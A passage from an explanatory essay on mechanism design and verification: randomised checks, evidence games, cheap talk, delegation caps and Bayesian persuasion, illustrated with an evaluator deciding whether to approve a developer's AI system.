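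If the undeserving set is not convex, the receiver may need a lottery. In Glazer and Rubinstein's Example 8, two values each run from 1 to 5, and all 25 pairs are equally likely. The values could be ratings of a developer's two safeguards. The developer deserves acceptance if both ratings are at least 2 and they are not both exactly 2. The undeserving set is not convex because it contains (1, 5) and (5, 1) but not their average, (3, 3).

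Using a fair coin leads to 4.5 mistakes here. Of the ten undeserving types, all but (1, 1) can pass half the time by lying about one rating. Type (1, 1) would have to lie about both, so it always fails. A fixed rule must make a whole number of mistakes, and the L-principle rules out fewer than 4.5, so it makes at least 5. Accepting anyone with a first rating of at least 2 makes exactly 5. The difference is small, with error rates of 18 per cent for the coin and 20 per cent for the best fixed rule.

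A coin and a fixed rule can make the same number of mistakes but of different kinds. In another example, ratings run from 1 to 5 and the developer deserves acceptance if they add up to 6, 8 or 10. The coin and the rule "show me a 5" both make 8 mistakes. All 8 of the coin's mistakes are wrong acceptances, whereas the fixed rule wrongly accepts 4 types and wrongly rejects 4. Developers prefer the coin, which accepts them with probability 17/25 instead of 9/25. An evaluator who thinks that releasing an unsafe system is worse than delaying a safe one should prefer the fixed rule. If it is much worse, rejecting everyone may be better than either.

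### Why a fair coin is enough

Glazer and Rubinstein prove that with two facts and finitely many types, the receiver never needs a lottery more complicated than a fair coin, so the best lottery never requires odds such as 37 to 63.

They first show that the inequalities from the L-principle are the only constraints that matter. The receiver can solve a linear programme to find the mistake probabilities that satisfy them all with the lowest total loss, then build a rule that produces exactly those probabilities. After a claim of (i, j), an undeserving sender whose first fact is i succeeds only if the receiver checks the first fact. The receiver therefore checks it with a probability no higher than the lowest success probability the solution allows any such sender. It sets the probability of checking the second fact in the same way and, with the remaining probability, rejects the claim without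 checking either fact.

Proposition 2 says that the receiver can reject anyone who admits to being undeserving and respond to every other claim in one of four ways:

- reject it;
- toss a fair coin to decide whether to reject it or check one particular fact;
- toss a fair coin to decide which fact to check;
- check one particular fact for certain.

The proof relies on a theorem from Alon's *Problems and results in Extremal Combinatorics- II*. A linear programme of this kind always has an optimal solution at a corner of the set of possible solutions, and Alon proves that every mistake probability at a corner is 0, ½ or 1.

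The idea is clearest when the constraints require the success probabilities of certain pairs of liars to add up to 1. Along a chain of such pairs, the probabilities alternate between x and 1 − x. If any liar in the chain has probability 0 or 1, all the others have probability 0 or 1 too. If the chain returns to its starting point after an odd number of steps, then x = 1 − x, so x is ½. After an even number of steps, x could take a range of values, so the solution would not be a corner. A coin helps in the example with three attack methods because it contains a loop of three liars.

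A single toss of a fair coin may not be enough when there are three facts. In Sher's three-fact example from the previous section, checking each fact a third of the time gives the minimum of 8/3 mistakes among the 8 types. With one toss, every mistake probability is a multiple of ½, so the total is too. The receiver therefore makes at least 3 mistakes, which is no better than the best fixed rule.

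### Rejecting a claim before checking it

In one of the four responses, the receiver hears a claim that would justify acceptance if it were true, yet half the time it rejects the claim without checking anything. But in their 2006 paper, Glazer and Rubinstein say that randomising the final decision would not help the receiver in the 2004 model.

Their Example 7 shows why outright rejection can be useful. The first value runs from 1 to 8 and the second from 1 to 7, with all 56 pairs equally likely. The deserving types are (6, 6), (6, 7) and every pair in which both values are at most 5 and do not sum to 6. After any claim from this last group, the receiver tosses a fair coin to decide which value to check. The table compares the receiver's options after a claim of (6, 6) or (6, 7).

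| Response to a claim of (6, 6) or (6, 7) | Expected mistakes |
|---|---|
| Always reject | 17 |
| Always check the first value | 17.5 |
| Check either value with equal probability | 17 |
| Reject half the time, otherwise check the first value | 16 |

Five undeserving types, (6, 1) to (6, 5), have a first value of 6. They can already succeed half the time by making other claims, so giving them the same odds here does no further harm. If the receiver always checked the first value, these five types would always succeed. If it sometimes checked the second value, it would sometimes accept four other types that otherwise never succeed, such as (7, 6). Rejecting half the time avoids both problems, but it sometimes turns away the two deserving types.

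The two papers are consistent because outright rejection is already one of the options in the 2004 lottery. The receiver could instead check the first value every time and toss the coin only if that value is 6, which would leave every type's chance of acceptance unchanged.

The proof of the L-principle holds for any acceptance chances α₁ and α₂ between 0 and 1. A receiver who randomises after the check therefore faces the same lower bound on mistakes, and a rule that does not randomise then already reaches it. The theorem that random answers are unnecessary when the sender selects the evidence does not apply here, because the receiver also randomises its checks. Without random checks, the 2004 model is a special case of the 2006 one, and a fixed rule is again enough.

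### Keeping to the lottery

In the checking game from the first section, the evaluator wanted to skip the check once the developer had taken care. Here the evaluator has a reason to check, because some developers who make a persuasive claim are lying. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that the optimal rules they construct for finite problems are credible.

Suppose a developer claims that two teams used different methods, out of ten possible methods, and that undeserving developers spread their lies evenly. A developer with methods (3, 3) can replace either method with any of the nine others, so it has 18 possible lies. A claim of (3, 7) is then 90 per cent likely to be true. There is a 5 per cent chance that both teams used method 3 and a 5 per cent chance that both used method 7. If the evaluator accepts without an audit, it makes a mistake 10 per cent of the time. Auditing either team cuts this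 to 5 per cent, so the evaluator is willing to audit and to let the coin choose the team.

When the rule sometimes rejects a claim outright, the receiver must be willing to reject it as well as to check it. In the equilibrium that Glazer and Rubinstein construct, such a claim is equally likely to be entirely true, false only about the first fact or false only about the second. The receiver therefore makes a mistake one third of the time whether it rejects the claim, checks the first fact or checks the second.

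This depends on how the liars behave. If they all lied about the second team, the evaluator would want to audit that team every time. While the coin is fair, a lie about just one team works equally often whichever team it is about, so the liars have no reason to favour the second team or to spread their lies evenly. An evaluator that can commit to the coin does not have to rely on an even spread.

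### Learning everything from one check

In these examples, the evaluator makes some mistakes even with the best lottery. *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification* (Carroll and Egorov, 2019) shows that a single random check can sometimes reveal the whole truth if the sender wants to make the best possible impression rather than just get a yes.

In their leading example, a firm wants to learn a programmer's maths skill x and coding skill y, but can give him only one test. He wants the firm's estimate of x + y to be as high as possible, perhaps because his salary depends on it. If the firm always gives the maths test, it learns nothing about his coding. If it lets him choose the test, it learns how good he is at his better skill, but only that he is worse at the other.

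The firm can learn both skills by asking him to report the share p = x/(x + y) and giving him the maths test with probability p and the coding test otherwise. For example, a candidate with skills of 0.6 and 0.3 reports ⅔. Whether the firm sees 0.6 in maths or 0.3 in coding, it can work out the other score.

He gains nothing by misreporting. If he reports q instead, a maths score of x leads the firm to believe that his total is x/q, and a coding score of y leads it to believe that the total is y/(1 − q). On average, the firm's estimate is

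q · x/q + (1 − q) · y/(1 − q) = x + y.

If the candidate above claims equal skills, the firm estimates his total at 1.2 after a maths test and 0.6 after a coding test. These average 0.9, his true total. If he exaggerates his coding, he looks better after a maths test, but that test becomes less likely and he looks worse after a coding test.

To generalise this, let V(a₁, a₂) be the sender's payoff when the receiver believes that its qualities are a₁ and a₂. Higher qualities never lower the payoff, and V(0, 0) = 0. A sender with qualities (a₁, 0) might claim (a₁, a₂), which works if the receiver checks the first quality. Suppose that the receiver treats anyone it catches lying as the worst type. If it checks the qualities with probabilities p₁ and p₂, it deters this lie only if p₁V(a₁, a₂) ≤ V(a₁, 0). To deter the corresponding lie by a sender with (0, a₂), it needs p₂V(a₁, a₂) ≤ V(0, a₂).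 Since p₁ and p₂ add up to 1, both can hold only if

V(a₁, a₂) ≤ V(a₁, 0) + V(0, a₂).

Carroll and Egorov prove that the receiver can learn everything if and only if this holds for every type. With more than two qualities, the condition is

V(a) ≤ Σ λ_S V(a|S),

where a|S keeps the qualities in the set S and sets the rest to zero. It must hold for every choice of non-negative weights λ_S such that, for each quality, the weights of the sets containing it add up to 1.

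The condition always holds when the qualities are substitutes, meaning that more of one does not make the other more valuable. For example, if only the better quality counts, the receiver can check whichever one the sender reports as higher. The condition fails when the qualities are strict complements, so that each makes the other more valuable. It also fails if only the weaker quality counts, as when a system is only as safe as the weaker of two safeguards. A developer with one perfect safeguard and one useless one would then gain from claiming that both were perfect. Since either safeguard could be the useless one, the evaluator would have to check both every time to deter this.

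To use this method, the receiver has to know how its beliefs affect the sender's payoff, but not how common each type of sender is. The method also works if the sender dislikes risk, because an honest sender knows what the receiver will conclude, while a liar takes a gamble. The receiver may not need to commit to the method in advance, since it expects to reach the same conclusion whichever quality it checks.

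If checking had a small cost, the firm would have no reason to pay for a test once the candidate had truthfully reported both skills. If he had reported only the share p, the firm would still need a score to work out how skilled he was. Reporting only p also works better when he is slightly wrong about his own skills, because the firm does not treat a slightly unexpected score as proof of a lie. But Carroll and Egorov note that students may not know their relative strengths well, and that a single exam question may be a poor measure of either skill. An examiner might therefore prefer to ask several.

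Their condition also shows why some mistakes were unavoidable in the examples with ratings. Suppose that V is 1 for types the receiver should accept and 0 for the rest, and that higher values never count against the sender. The condition then requires every deserving type to have one value that would justify acceptance even if the other were zero. The receiver could then ask to see that value, so a fixed rule would make no mistakes. Under these assumptions, a random check can reduce the number of mistakes, but it can eliminate them only where a fixed rule would too.

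## Answers between full acceptance and refusal

An evaluator can often do more than approve or refuse a system. It can approve the system for a few trusted users, for a limited time or without one of its features. It matters how much the developer values such a restricted release, which may be almost as much as a full release or hardly more than a refusal. The evaluator can instead offer a gamble that the developer likes exactly as much as the restricted release, and it gains by doing so if the gamble suits its own interests better.

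### Replacing a lottery with a sure answer

Suppose the payoffs from three possible answers are as follows.

| | Refusal | Restricted release | Full release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Evaluator, if the system is safe | 0 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Evaluator, if it is unsafe | 0 | −0.2 | −1 |

When a developer shows a particular report, the evaluator tosses a fair coin to choose between full release and refusal. The developer's expected payoff is 0.5, and the evaluator's is 0.5 if the system is safe and −0.5 if it is not. If the evaluator grants a restricted release instead, the developer's payoff is still 0.5, so developers have no reason to show different evidence. The evaluator now gets 0.7 if the system is safe and −0.2 if it is not, which is better in both cases.

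In general, let u(a) be the sender's utility from answer a, and suppose that the receiver's utility when it faces type x is c_x(u(a)). The receiver can replace a lottery with the sure answer â that the sender values equally, so that u(â) = E[u(a)]. Every statement remains as attractive as it was, and senders behave as before. If c_x is concave, meaning that its graph never dips below a straight line between two of its points, then

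E[c_x(u(a))] ≤ c_x(E[u(a)]) = c_x(u(â)).

The receiver therefore does at least as well against every type. This is the concavity condition in Sher's 2011 paper. When the receiver's utility is a concave transformation of the sender's, neither randomisation nor commitment helps the receiver.

With only three answers, there may be no sure answer that the sender values exactly as much as the lottery. Suppose the evaluator grants full release with probability 0.3 and otherwise refuses. It can instead grant a restricted release with probability 0.6, which the developer also values at 0.3. This raises the evaluator's payoff from 0.3 to 0.42 for a safe system and from −0.3 to −0.12 for an unsafe one. The new rule is still random, but it mixes only neighbouring answers, so the evaluator's payoff changes in a straight line with the probability. The evaluator can then remove the remaining lotteries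 as it would if it could only say yes or no. The condition always holds when those are the only two answers, because there is no third point that could fall below the line between them.

### When the middle answer is the worst one

Glazer and Rubinstein give an example with three answers in which the condition fails. Their example is purely numerical, but it could describe a foundation that funds building projects. Forty per cent of applicants have large projects and 60 per cent have small ones. A small grant would leave a large project half built, and a large grant would waste more money than a small project is worth. The foundation gets 1 from making the right grant, −1 from making the wrong one and 0 from giving nothing.

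Every applicant prefers a large grant to a small one and a small one to nothing. Applicants with small projects can show a builder's quote that proves how little they need, but applicants with large projects have no evidence to show.

| Answer without a quote | Answer with a quote | Foundation's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Large grant | Small grant | −0.2 |
| Small grant | Small grant | 0.2 |
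| Nothing | Small grant | 0.6 |

The third rule is the best fixed rule, but it funds no large projects. It is also not credible, because an applicant without a quote must have a large project, and the foundation would rather give that applicant a large grant. If applicants expected that, those with small projects would hide their quotes. A foundation that cannot commit therefore has an expected payoff of 0.2, the same as if it gave everybody a small grant.

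A lottery can improve on the best fixed rule. Glazer and Rubinstein specify only how applicants rank the answers, so this example assumes that a large grant is worth 1 to an applicant, a small one v and nothing 0. The foundation gives a small grant to anyone who shows a quote. It gives anyone else a large grant with probability q and otherwise nothing. If q is at most v, an applicant with a small project loses nothing by showing its quote. The foundation's expected payoff is then 0.6 + 0.4q, which reaches 0.6 + 0.4v at q = v. If v is ½, the foundation gets 0.8.

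No other rule does better. An applicant with a small project can always hide its quote, so it must do at least as well as one with a large project. To raise the chance for large projects above v, the foundation would also have to give large grants to some small projects, and it would lose more on these than it gained on the large ones.

The concavity condition fails only for large projects. As the applicant's utility rises from 0 to v to 1, the foundation's payoff goes from 0 to −1 to 1, so the middle point is far below the line between the other two. The foundation therefore does much better with a gamble between a large grant and nothing than with a small grant that the applicant values equally. For small projects, the foundation's payoff goes from 0 to 1 to −1, which is concave, so the optimal rule gives these applicants a sure answer.

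Suppose that a small grant lets a large project go ahead in a reduced form, worth w to the foundation instead of −1. Giving everyone a small grant yields 0.6 + 0.4w. This is as good as the lottery once w reaches v, the point where the foundation's payoff becomes concave. The fixed rule is then also credible, because if everyone applies without a quote, the foundation knows only that 60 per cent of the projects are small, and a small grant is its best response.

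The foundation needs to know more to use the lottery than to use a fixed rule. The best fixed rule works for any v, because it depends only on the applicants' ranking. The lottery works only if q does not exceed v. If v is 0.5 and the foundation sets q at 0.51, applicants with small projects will hide their quotes and take the lottery, and the foundation's payoff will fall from about 0.8 to about −0.1. At q = 0.4, the payoff is 0.76. A foundation that is unsure about v should therefore choose a q that is probably below it.

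### Ratings and other graded rewards

When the receiver can adjust its answer by any amount, as with a rating, commitment often has no value even if the sender can hide evidence. Hart, Kremer and Perry (2017), in *Evidence Games*, show that under natural conditions the outcome is the same whether the receiver commits to a reward for each piece of evidence or chooses the reward after seeing it. In their setting, as Jiang (2020) describes it in *Equilibrium Refinement in Finite Evidence Games*, the sender always wants a higher reward, and whatever the receiver believes, its expected payoff rises with the reward up to a single peak and then falls. The sender also discloses everything when it has nothing to lose, and the receiver takes unexpected evidence at face value.

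Jiang gives an example that shows why commitment doesn't help. An aircraft manufacturer submits a design that is equally likely to be good or bad. If the design is bad, the manufacturer has evidence of failures with probability 2/3, and it can hide that evidence. The regulator rates the design on a continuous scale, where the correct rating is 1 for a good design and 0 for a bad one. The regulator's loss is the square of the difference between its rating and the correct one. In equilibrium, the manufacturer hides all evidence of failures and the regulator gives a rating of ½, so the regulator's expected loss is 0.25.

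If the manufacturer had to disclose failures, the regulator would rate those designs at 0 and the others at ¾, and its loss would fall to 0.125. But the manufacturer will show a failure voluntarily only if the regulator promises it at least as high a rating as it would get for silence. The best such promise is a rating of ½ either way, which brings the loss back to 0.25. Ben-Porath and colleagues explain that, in general, a receiver with commitment could reward weak senders for revealing their weakness, but it wants this information only to give them less.

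This comparison does not allow for random ratings, which Hart and colleagues discussed in a separate note in 2016. In the aircraft example, random ratings don't help if the manufacturer cares only about its average rating. The regulator's payoff is then concave in the manufacturer's payoff for both kinds of design, so the regulator can replace any random rating with its average without doing worse.

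The prediction that Hart and colleagues derive can fail when there are only a few possible answers. Suppose the regulator can only approve or reject, gaining 1 from approving a good design and losing 2 from approving a bad one. It will approve if it thinks the design is more than ⅔ likely to be good. If the manufacturer always discloses failures, a design with none disclosed is 75 per cent likely to be good. The regulator approves it, so the manufacturer would rather hide failures. If the manufacturer always hides failures, the regulator rejects every design, and the manufacturer has nothing to lose by telling the truth. Jiang shows that no equilibrium satisfies the requirement that the sender be honest whenever it has nothing to lose by it. Still, the regulator rejects everything in every equilibrium, which is also the best it could do by committing.

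The result of Ben-Porath and colleagues, that a receiver facing several senders needs neither commitment nor randomisation, assumes that each sender can show all its evidence at once, which was impossible in the example with five tests. It also assumes that the receiver's payoff has the form

u₀(a) + Σ uᵢ(a)vᵢ(tᵢ),

where uᵢ(a) is sender i's utility from answer a and vᵢ(tᵢ) measures how much the receiver wants to please a sender of type tᵢ. The foundation's payoff doesn't fit this form. Learning that a project is large makes the foundation keener to give a large grant but less keen to give a small one, although applicants like both.

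One of their examples is a dean who can give a post to one of several departments. Suppose that each department's candidate is equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1, and that the department can prove the value half the time. A department with proof will show it only if the value is higher than what the dean would infer from silence, which we can call v\*. Silence comes from departments without proof, whose candidates average ½, and from departments hiding values below v\*, which average v\*/2. So

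v\* = (½ · ½ + ½v\* · v\*/2) / (½ + ½v\*),

which gives v\* = √2 − 1, or about 0.41. An optimal rule for the dean is to pick a favoured department and give it the post unless another department proves a value above 0.41. In that case, the highest proven value wins. If no department offers proof, the dean could also draw lots among them, but would gain nothing by it because all the candidates look equally good.

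### A gamble in place of evidence

If the sender can only talk and every type prefers higher answers, the receiver learns nothing under a fixed rule, because every type will make whichever claim earns the highest answer. A lottery can sometimes make the claims informative. *Adversarial Elicitation* (Iakovlev, 2026) gives the example of an audit company that must score a bank from 0 to 1. The bank has high standards with probability ρ, which is below one half. If the score is a, the company's payoff is a when the bank has high standards and 1 − a when it has low ones. The bank's utility is √a, so it is risk-averse.

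If the company ignores what the bank tells it, its best score is 0, which gives it an expected payoff of 1 − ρ. It can do better with what Iakovlev calls a "firm-but-fair" policy. The company fixes a number ū. A bank that claims high standards gets a score of 1 with probability ū and a score of 0 otherwise. A bank that admits to low standards gets a score of ū² for certain. Both options give the bank an expected utility of ū, so it has no reason to lie. The company's expected payoff is

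ρū + (1 − ρ)(1 − ū²).

This is highest at ū = ρ/(2(1 − ρ)), where it equals

1 − ρ + ρ²/(4(1 − ρ)).

For ρ = 0.4, the best ū is one third. Claiming high standards gives the bank a one in three chance of full marks, and admitting to low standards gives it a sure score of 1/9. The company gets about 0.667, compared with 0.6 if it ignores the bank. Honest banks with high standards score three times as much on average as honest banks with low standards, but they risk a zero.

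The company gains because it does not mind risk and the bank does. If the bank also cared only about its average score, any two claims it found equally attractive would have the same average, and the company would be back at 0.6. A stronger dislike of risk helps the company more, and if the bank's utility were the cube root of its score, the best policy of this kind would yield about 0.726. The company could also gain from a bank that enjoyed risk. If the bank's utility were the square of its score, the company could give a sure score of ⅓ for a claim of high standards and a one-in-nine chance of full marks for an admission of low ones, which again yields 0.667.

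The concavity condition predicts when the company uses a lottery. As a function of the bank's utility u, the company's payoff is u² if the bank has high standards and 1 − u² if it has low ones. The company uses a lottery in the first case, because u² is convex, and gives a sure score in the second, because 1 − u² is concave. Iakovlev proves a general version for any finite number of types. The receiver promises the sender the same expected utility whatever the sender claims, then provides it in the way that would be best for the receiver if the claim were true.

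However, the company relies on the bank to tell the truth when it gains nothing by doing so. If every bank claimed high standards, the company's payoff in the example would be 0.533, which is worse than ignoring the claims. If every bank lied, the payoff would be 0.444. The foundation could give applicants a strict reason to show their quotes by lowering q a little, because applicants with large projects had no quotes to show. The audit company cannot do this because both types of bank have the same preferences and can make the same claims. If either claim became slightly more attractive, all banks would make it.

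Iakovlev's remedy is to commit only part of the time. Suppose that a binding plan applies with probability ½ and gives a score of 1 for a claim of high standards and 0 for a claim of low standards. The rest of the time, the company uses its discretion to set the score equal to the probability it assigns to the bank having high standards. Suppose also that the bank's payoff is proportional to its score. Banks will make both claims only if the two are equally attractive. Since the "high" claim scores one point more under the binding plan, it must score one point less under discretion. This requires every bank with high standards to claim low ones and every bank with low standards to claim high ones. The company can then infer each bank's true standards because every claim is false, which Iakovlev calls the Socrates effect.

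The company gives the wrong score whenever the plan binds. It can avoid most of this loss by making the plan bind nearly always and designing it so that both claims are almost equally attractive. Iakovlev proves that, with two types, the receiver can guarantee itself a payoff arbitrarily close to the full-commitment optimum, provided only one way of reporting moves the discretionary answer as far as possible. His audit example doesn't meet this condition, because the company's preferred score jumps from 0 to 1 once it thinks high standards are more likely than not. Partly truthful reports can therefore sway it as much as fully truthful ones.

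The guarantee is usually weaker with more than two types. In an example with three types of insurance customer, the insurer can guarantee itself only 0.23, compared with about 0.21 without communication and 0.27 with full commitment if customers cooperate. Iakovlev also excludes the case where every sender makes the same claim, which none of these rules can prevent. He interprets the binding plan as an algorithm and the discretion as a human reviewer, and concludes that full automation is never the best choice for a receiver worried about the worst case.

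### A sender who wants slightly too much

A sender's interests may also be fairly close to the receiver's. Suppose the evaluator decides how many people may use a new system. It wants to allow θ million, where θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, but only the developer knows θ. The developer wants 100,000 more users, or (θ + 0.1) million. Each loses the square of the distance between the number chosen and its own ideal, and the evaluator cannot check the developer's claims. Set-ups like this are standard in the literature on cheap talk, which Iakovlev traces to a 1982 paper by Crawford and Sobel.

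| Arrangement | Evaluator's expected loss |
|---|---|
| No communication | 0.0833 |
| Cheap talk, best equilibrium | 0.0308 |
| Cheap talk with the best noise | 0.0300 |
| Binding cap of 0.9 million users | 0.0087 |

Without communication, the evaluator always allows half a million users. With cheap talk, the developer can credibly say only whether θ is above or below 0.3, and the evaluator answers with the middle of the range, 0.15 or 0.65. A developer whose θ is exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is halfway between the two answers, so it is indifferent. More precise claims would not be credible, because each range has to be 0.4 longer than the one below it. Three ranges would therefore need a total length of more than 1.2, but θ runs only from 0 to 1.

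An unreliable line between the developer and the evaluator can help a little. Suppose the developer says whether θ is below 0.04, between 0.04 and 0.32, or above 0.32, and the line changes either of the higher claims into the lowest one with probability 1/126. When the evaluator hears the lowest claim, it allows for this error and answers 0.1 instead of 0.02. Developers with a θ below 0.04 are then willing to make the lowest claim, whereas an answer of 0.02 would lead some of them to exaggerate. The other two answers are 0.18 and 0.66. The developer in effect faces a random answer, since a claim above 0.32 usually leads to 0.66 but occasionally to 0.1. The evaluator doesn't need to commit to these answers, because each is its best estimate given what it hears, but it must be unable to repair the line.

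There is a limit to what noise can achieve. Write m(θ) for the average answer a developer receives and S(θ) for its expected loss. Because the developer already makes its best claim, S(θ) changes at the rate −2(m(θ) − θ − 0.1) as θ rises. If the evaluator always answers with its best estimate of θ, then m(θ) averages ½ and the evaluator's expected loss is ⅓ minus the average of θm(θ). Combining these facts by integration gives

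evaluator's loss = (0.09 + S(0))/3.

Without communication, a developer with θ = 0 wants 0.1 but gets 0.5, so S(0) is 0.16. With two claims, it gets 0.15, so S(0) is 0.0025. With the noisy line, it gets exactly what it wants, so the receiver's loss is 0.03, which no other kind of noise can reduce.

Committing to a cap works much better. The evaluator lets the developer choose any number of users up to 0.9 million, an arrangement economists call delegation. If θ is below 0.8, the developer chooses 0.1 million too many and the evaluator loses 0.01. If θ is higher, the developer chooses 0.9 million, which is sometimes too many and sometimes too few. The average loss is about 0.0087, compared with 0.01 without a cap. The rule is not credible, because the evaluator can infer from a request for 0.5 million that the right number is 0.4 million, and would then want to allow only that many. After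 a request for 0.9 million, the evaluator can infer only that θ is between 0.8 and 1, so it would still want to allow 0.9 million.

Adding a lottery to the cap cannot improve it. Under any rule, random or not, the evaluator's average loss is

average of S(θ) + 0.01 + 0.1 × (S(0) − S(1)).

The evaluator would therefore like the developer with the highest θ to be dissatisfied and all the others to be content. But developers with a θ just below 1 want almost the same thing, so they can't be much better off. Let S(1) be k². Changing a developer's ideal by some amount changes its root-mean-square distance from any lottery by at most that amount. If S(θ) were less than (k − (1 − θ))² for some θ above 1 − k, the developer with a θ of 1 would make the same claim as that developer and do better. For k up to 1, the average of S(θ) is therefore at least k³/3, and the evaluator's loss is at least

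k³/3 − 0.1k² + 0.01.

This is lowest at k = 0.2, where it equals the cap's 0.0087, and values of k above 1 do worse. The evaluator cannot use risk to its advantage as the audit company did, because an unpredictable answer harms the evaluator as much as the developer.

Kamenica and Lin prove that, with finitely many states and actions and outside knife-edge cases, a sender who can commit values commitment if and only if it values randomisation. A receiver can value commitment without valuing randomisation. Here, the evaluator gains a great deal by committing to a cap but nothing by randomising it.

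## Tests that the sender designs

In the models so far, the developer knew the facts before it made any claims. Suppose instead that it does not yet know whether its system is safe. It chooses a test, the evaluator sees how the test works, and the developer must report the result whatever it is. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) show that a developer in this position can still win approval much more often than its systems are safe. Their example is a prosecutor who chooses an investigation to persuade a judge, but the same numbers can describe a developer and an evaluator.

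Suppose 30 of 100 systems are safe, and the evaluator accepts a system whenever its posterior probability that the system is safe is at least 0.5. Without a test, the evaluator rejects every system. With a perfect test, it accepts the 30 safe ones. The developer's best test passes every safe system and 30 of the 70 unsafe ones.

| Result | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 30 | 30 |
| Fail | 0 | 40 |

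A pass brings the posterior to exactly 0.5, so the evaluator accepts the 60 systems that pass. It is right about 70 systems in total, the 30 safe ones it accepts and the 40 unsafe ones it rejects. It would also have been right about 70 if it had rejected every system without looking at a test. The evaluator knows the developer designed the test to get this result, but accepting is still a best response to a pass.

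The developer can choose any test it likes, but the posteriors must average out to the prior. Here, 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only restriction. If the evaluator accepts at a posterior of b or more, with b above 0.3, the developer can therefore win acceptance at most 0.3/b of the time. It reaches this limit by making every pass only just good enough and every failure a certain sign of danger. The evaluator's only mistakes are then the unsafe systems that pass, so it is right with probability

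1 − (0.3/b − 0.3) = 1.3 − 0.3/b.

### Setting a higher bar

By the formula, the evaluator is right 70 per cent of the time with a bar of 0.5, 96.7 per cent with a bar of 0.9 and 100 per cent with a bar of 1, so it gains by committing to a bar above 0.5. If it accepts only when it is certain that a system is safe, the developer's best option is to run a perfect test, which gets the 30 safe systems accepted. So when the developer can run any test for free, no lottery can improve on this fixed rule.

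Threatening to randomise works equally well. Suppose the evaluator tosses a fair coin whenever its posterior is 0.5. The test in the table then gets the developer 30 acceptances on average instead of 60, no more than a perfect test would. The threat must also cover stronger evidence, or the developer would aim for a posterior of 0.51. To cover it, the evaluator can accept with a probability equal to its posterior. A test that leads to posteriors of 0 and μ passes 0.3/μ of all systems, and the evaluator accepts a fraction μ of those, so it accepts 0.3 of all systems whatever the value of μ. If the evaluator accepts with a slightly lower probability at every posterior between 0 and 1, the developer strictly prefers the perfect test. The evaluator then sees only conclusive results and never has to randomise.

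Matching the odds to the posterior was a poor rule in the first section, where developers showed the same report whatever the evaluator did. Here the rule changes which test developers run, and it doesn't hurt the evaluator, because the evaluator never actually has to randomise.

If the evaluator cannot commit to its response, tossing a coin at a posterior of 0.5 achieves almost nothing. The evaluator is indifferent there, so tossing a coin is a best response, but the developer can avoid the coin toss by passing 42 per cent of unsafe systems instead of 43. The posterior after a pass then rises to 0.505, the evaluator accepts for certain, and the developer gets 59.4 per cent of systems accepted. In *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion*, Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2024) show that the sender gets its full persuasion payoff in every equilibrium, however the receiver breaks ties, if there are finitely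 many states and actions and every action that is ever optimal for the receiver is the only optimal one at some belief.

In a related result, Kamenica and Lin prove that the receiver does not randomise when the sender gets its persuasion payoff, except in knife-edge cases. A receiver who randomises without commitment is indifferent between the two actions. If the sender preferred one of them, it would do better if the receiver always took that action, so a sender who already gets its persuasion payoff must be indifferent too. When the sender has chosen its test optimally, both are indifferent at once only by coincidence. This never happens in the example, because the developer always prefers acceptance.

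Lipnowski and colleagues also give an example where ties do matter. A judge considers life imprisonment and the death penalty equally just for a guilty defendant, while the prosecutor would rather see an acquittal than an execution. The judge could impose a life sentence only when she is certain of guilt, and the death penalty when guilt is likely but not certain. The prosecutor would then reveal everything. This threat is credible without commitment because the judge loses nothing by carrying it out.

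The evaluator could also require a test without randomness. The developer's best test is partly random, since it passes some unsafe systems and fails others that are just as unsafe. Kamenica and Lin point out that a prosecutor who had to use a test without randomness would choose the fully informative one and win 30 per cent of cases. However, the restriction fails if the unsafe systems also differ in some irrelevant detail, such as the month in which training finished, because the developer could base the result on that detail and pass the same proportion as with the random test.

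### When some developers cannot run a perfect test

Requiring certainty is harsh on a developer that cannot prove its system safe. Suppose a developer has access to a perfect test with probability λ. Otherwise, its best test passes every safe system and 1 in 21 unsafe ones, so a pass gives a posterior of 0.9. The evaluator doesn't know which kind of developer it faces, and a developer with a perfect test can always run the weaker one instead.

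If the bar is 0.9, every developer runs the weaker test, because it passes 33.3 systems in 100, while a perfect test passes only 30. If the bar is certainty, developers with a perfect test use it, but the evaluator rejects every system from the other developers, including the safe ones.

The evaluator can avoid both problems by randomising. It rejects any system whose posterior probability of being safe is below 0.9, and accepts any other system with a probability equal to that posterior. The weaker test now leads to 33.3 × 0.9 = 30 acceptances, so a developer with a perfect test has no reason to use the weaker one instead. Out of 100 systems from developers without a perfect test, the evaluator rejects 3 safe systems and accepts 3 unsafe ones. The table shows how often each rule leads to the right decision.

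| Rule | Perfect test available | Only the weaker test | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept at 0.9 or above | 0.967 | 0.967 | 0.967 |
| Accept only at certainty | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 + 0.3λ |
| Accept at 0.9 nine times in ten | 1 | 0.94 | 0.94 + 0.06λ |

The lottery beats the bar at certainty for any λ below 1, and the bar at 0.9 for any λ above 4/9. If λ is 0.8, the evaluator is right 98.8 per cent of the time with the lottery, 96.7 per cent with a bar at 0.9 and 94 per cent with a bar at certainty. No other bar beats both of these bars.

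When the sender selected from evidence it already had, only the order of the acceptance probabilities mattered. Here their sizes matter too, because the developer chooses a test before it knows the result. It compares tests by the chance of passing multiplied by the chance of acceptance after a pass. If a perfect test is available, the developer chooses it when the chance of acceptance at 0.9 is 89 per cent but not when it is 91 per cent, although the order of the probabilities is the same in both cases.

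The lottery is equivalent to drawing the bar in advance, setting it at 0.9 with probability 0.9 and at certainty with probability 0.1. If developers knew the draw before choosing a test, the evaluator would be right with probability 0.94 + 0.03λ, the weighted average for the two fixed rules. Keeping the draw secret adds 0.03λ, because developers with a perfect test then use it every time instead of one time in ten.

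When λ is above 4/9, no rule of any kind improves on this lottery. Let A be the acceptance rate of developers who have only the weaker test. The evaluator's decisions about them are right with probability at most 0.7 + 0.8A, since each pass it accepts is nine times as likely to be safe as unsafe. Developers with a perfect test can imitate the others, so their acceptance rate must be at least A. If A is above 0.3, the evaluator must accept some of their unsafe systems, and it is right about them with probability at most 1.3 − A. As A rises above 0.3, the limit on overall accuracy changes at the rate

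0.8(1 − λ) − λ = 0.8 − 1.8λ,

which is negative when λ is above 4/9. Below 0.3, raising A helps with the weaker developers and does no harm elsewhere. The best value is therefore 0.3, which the lottery achieves.

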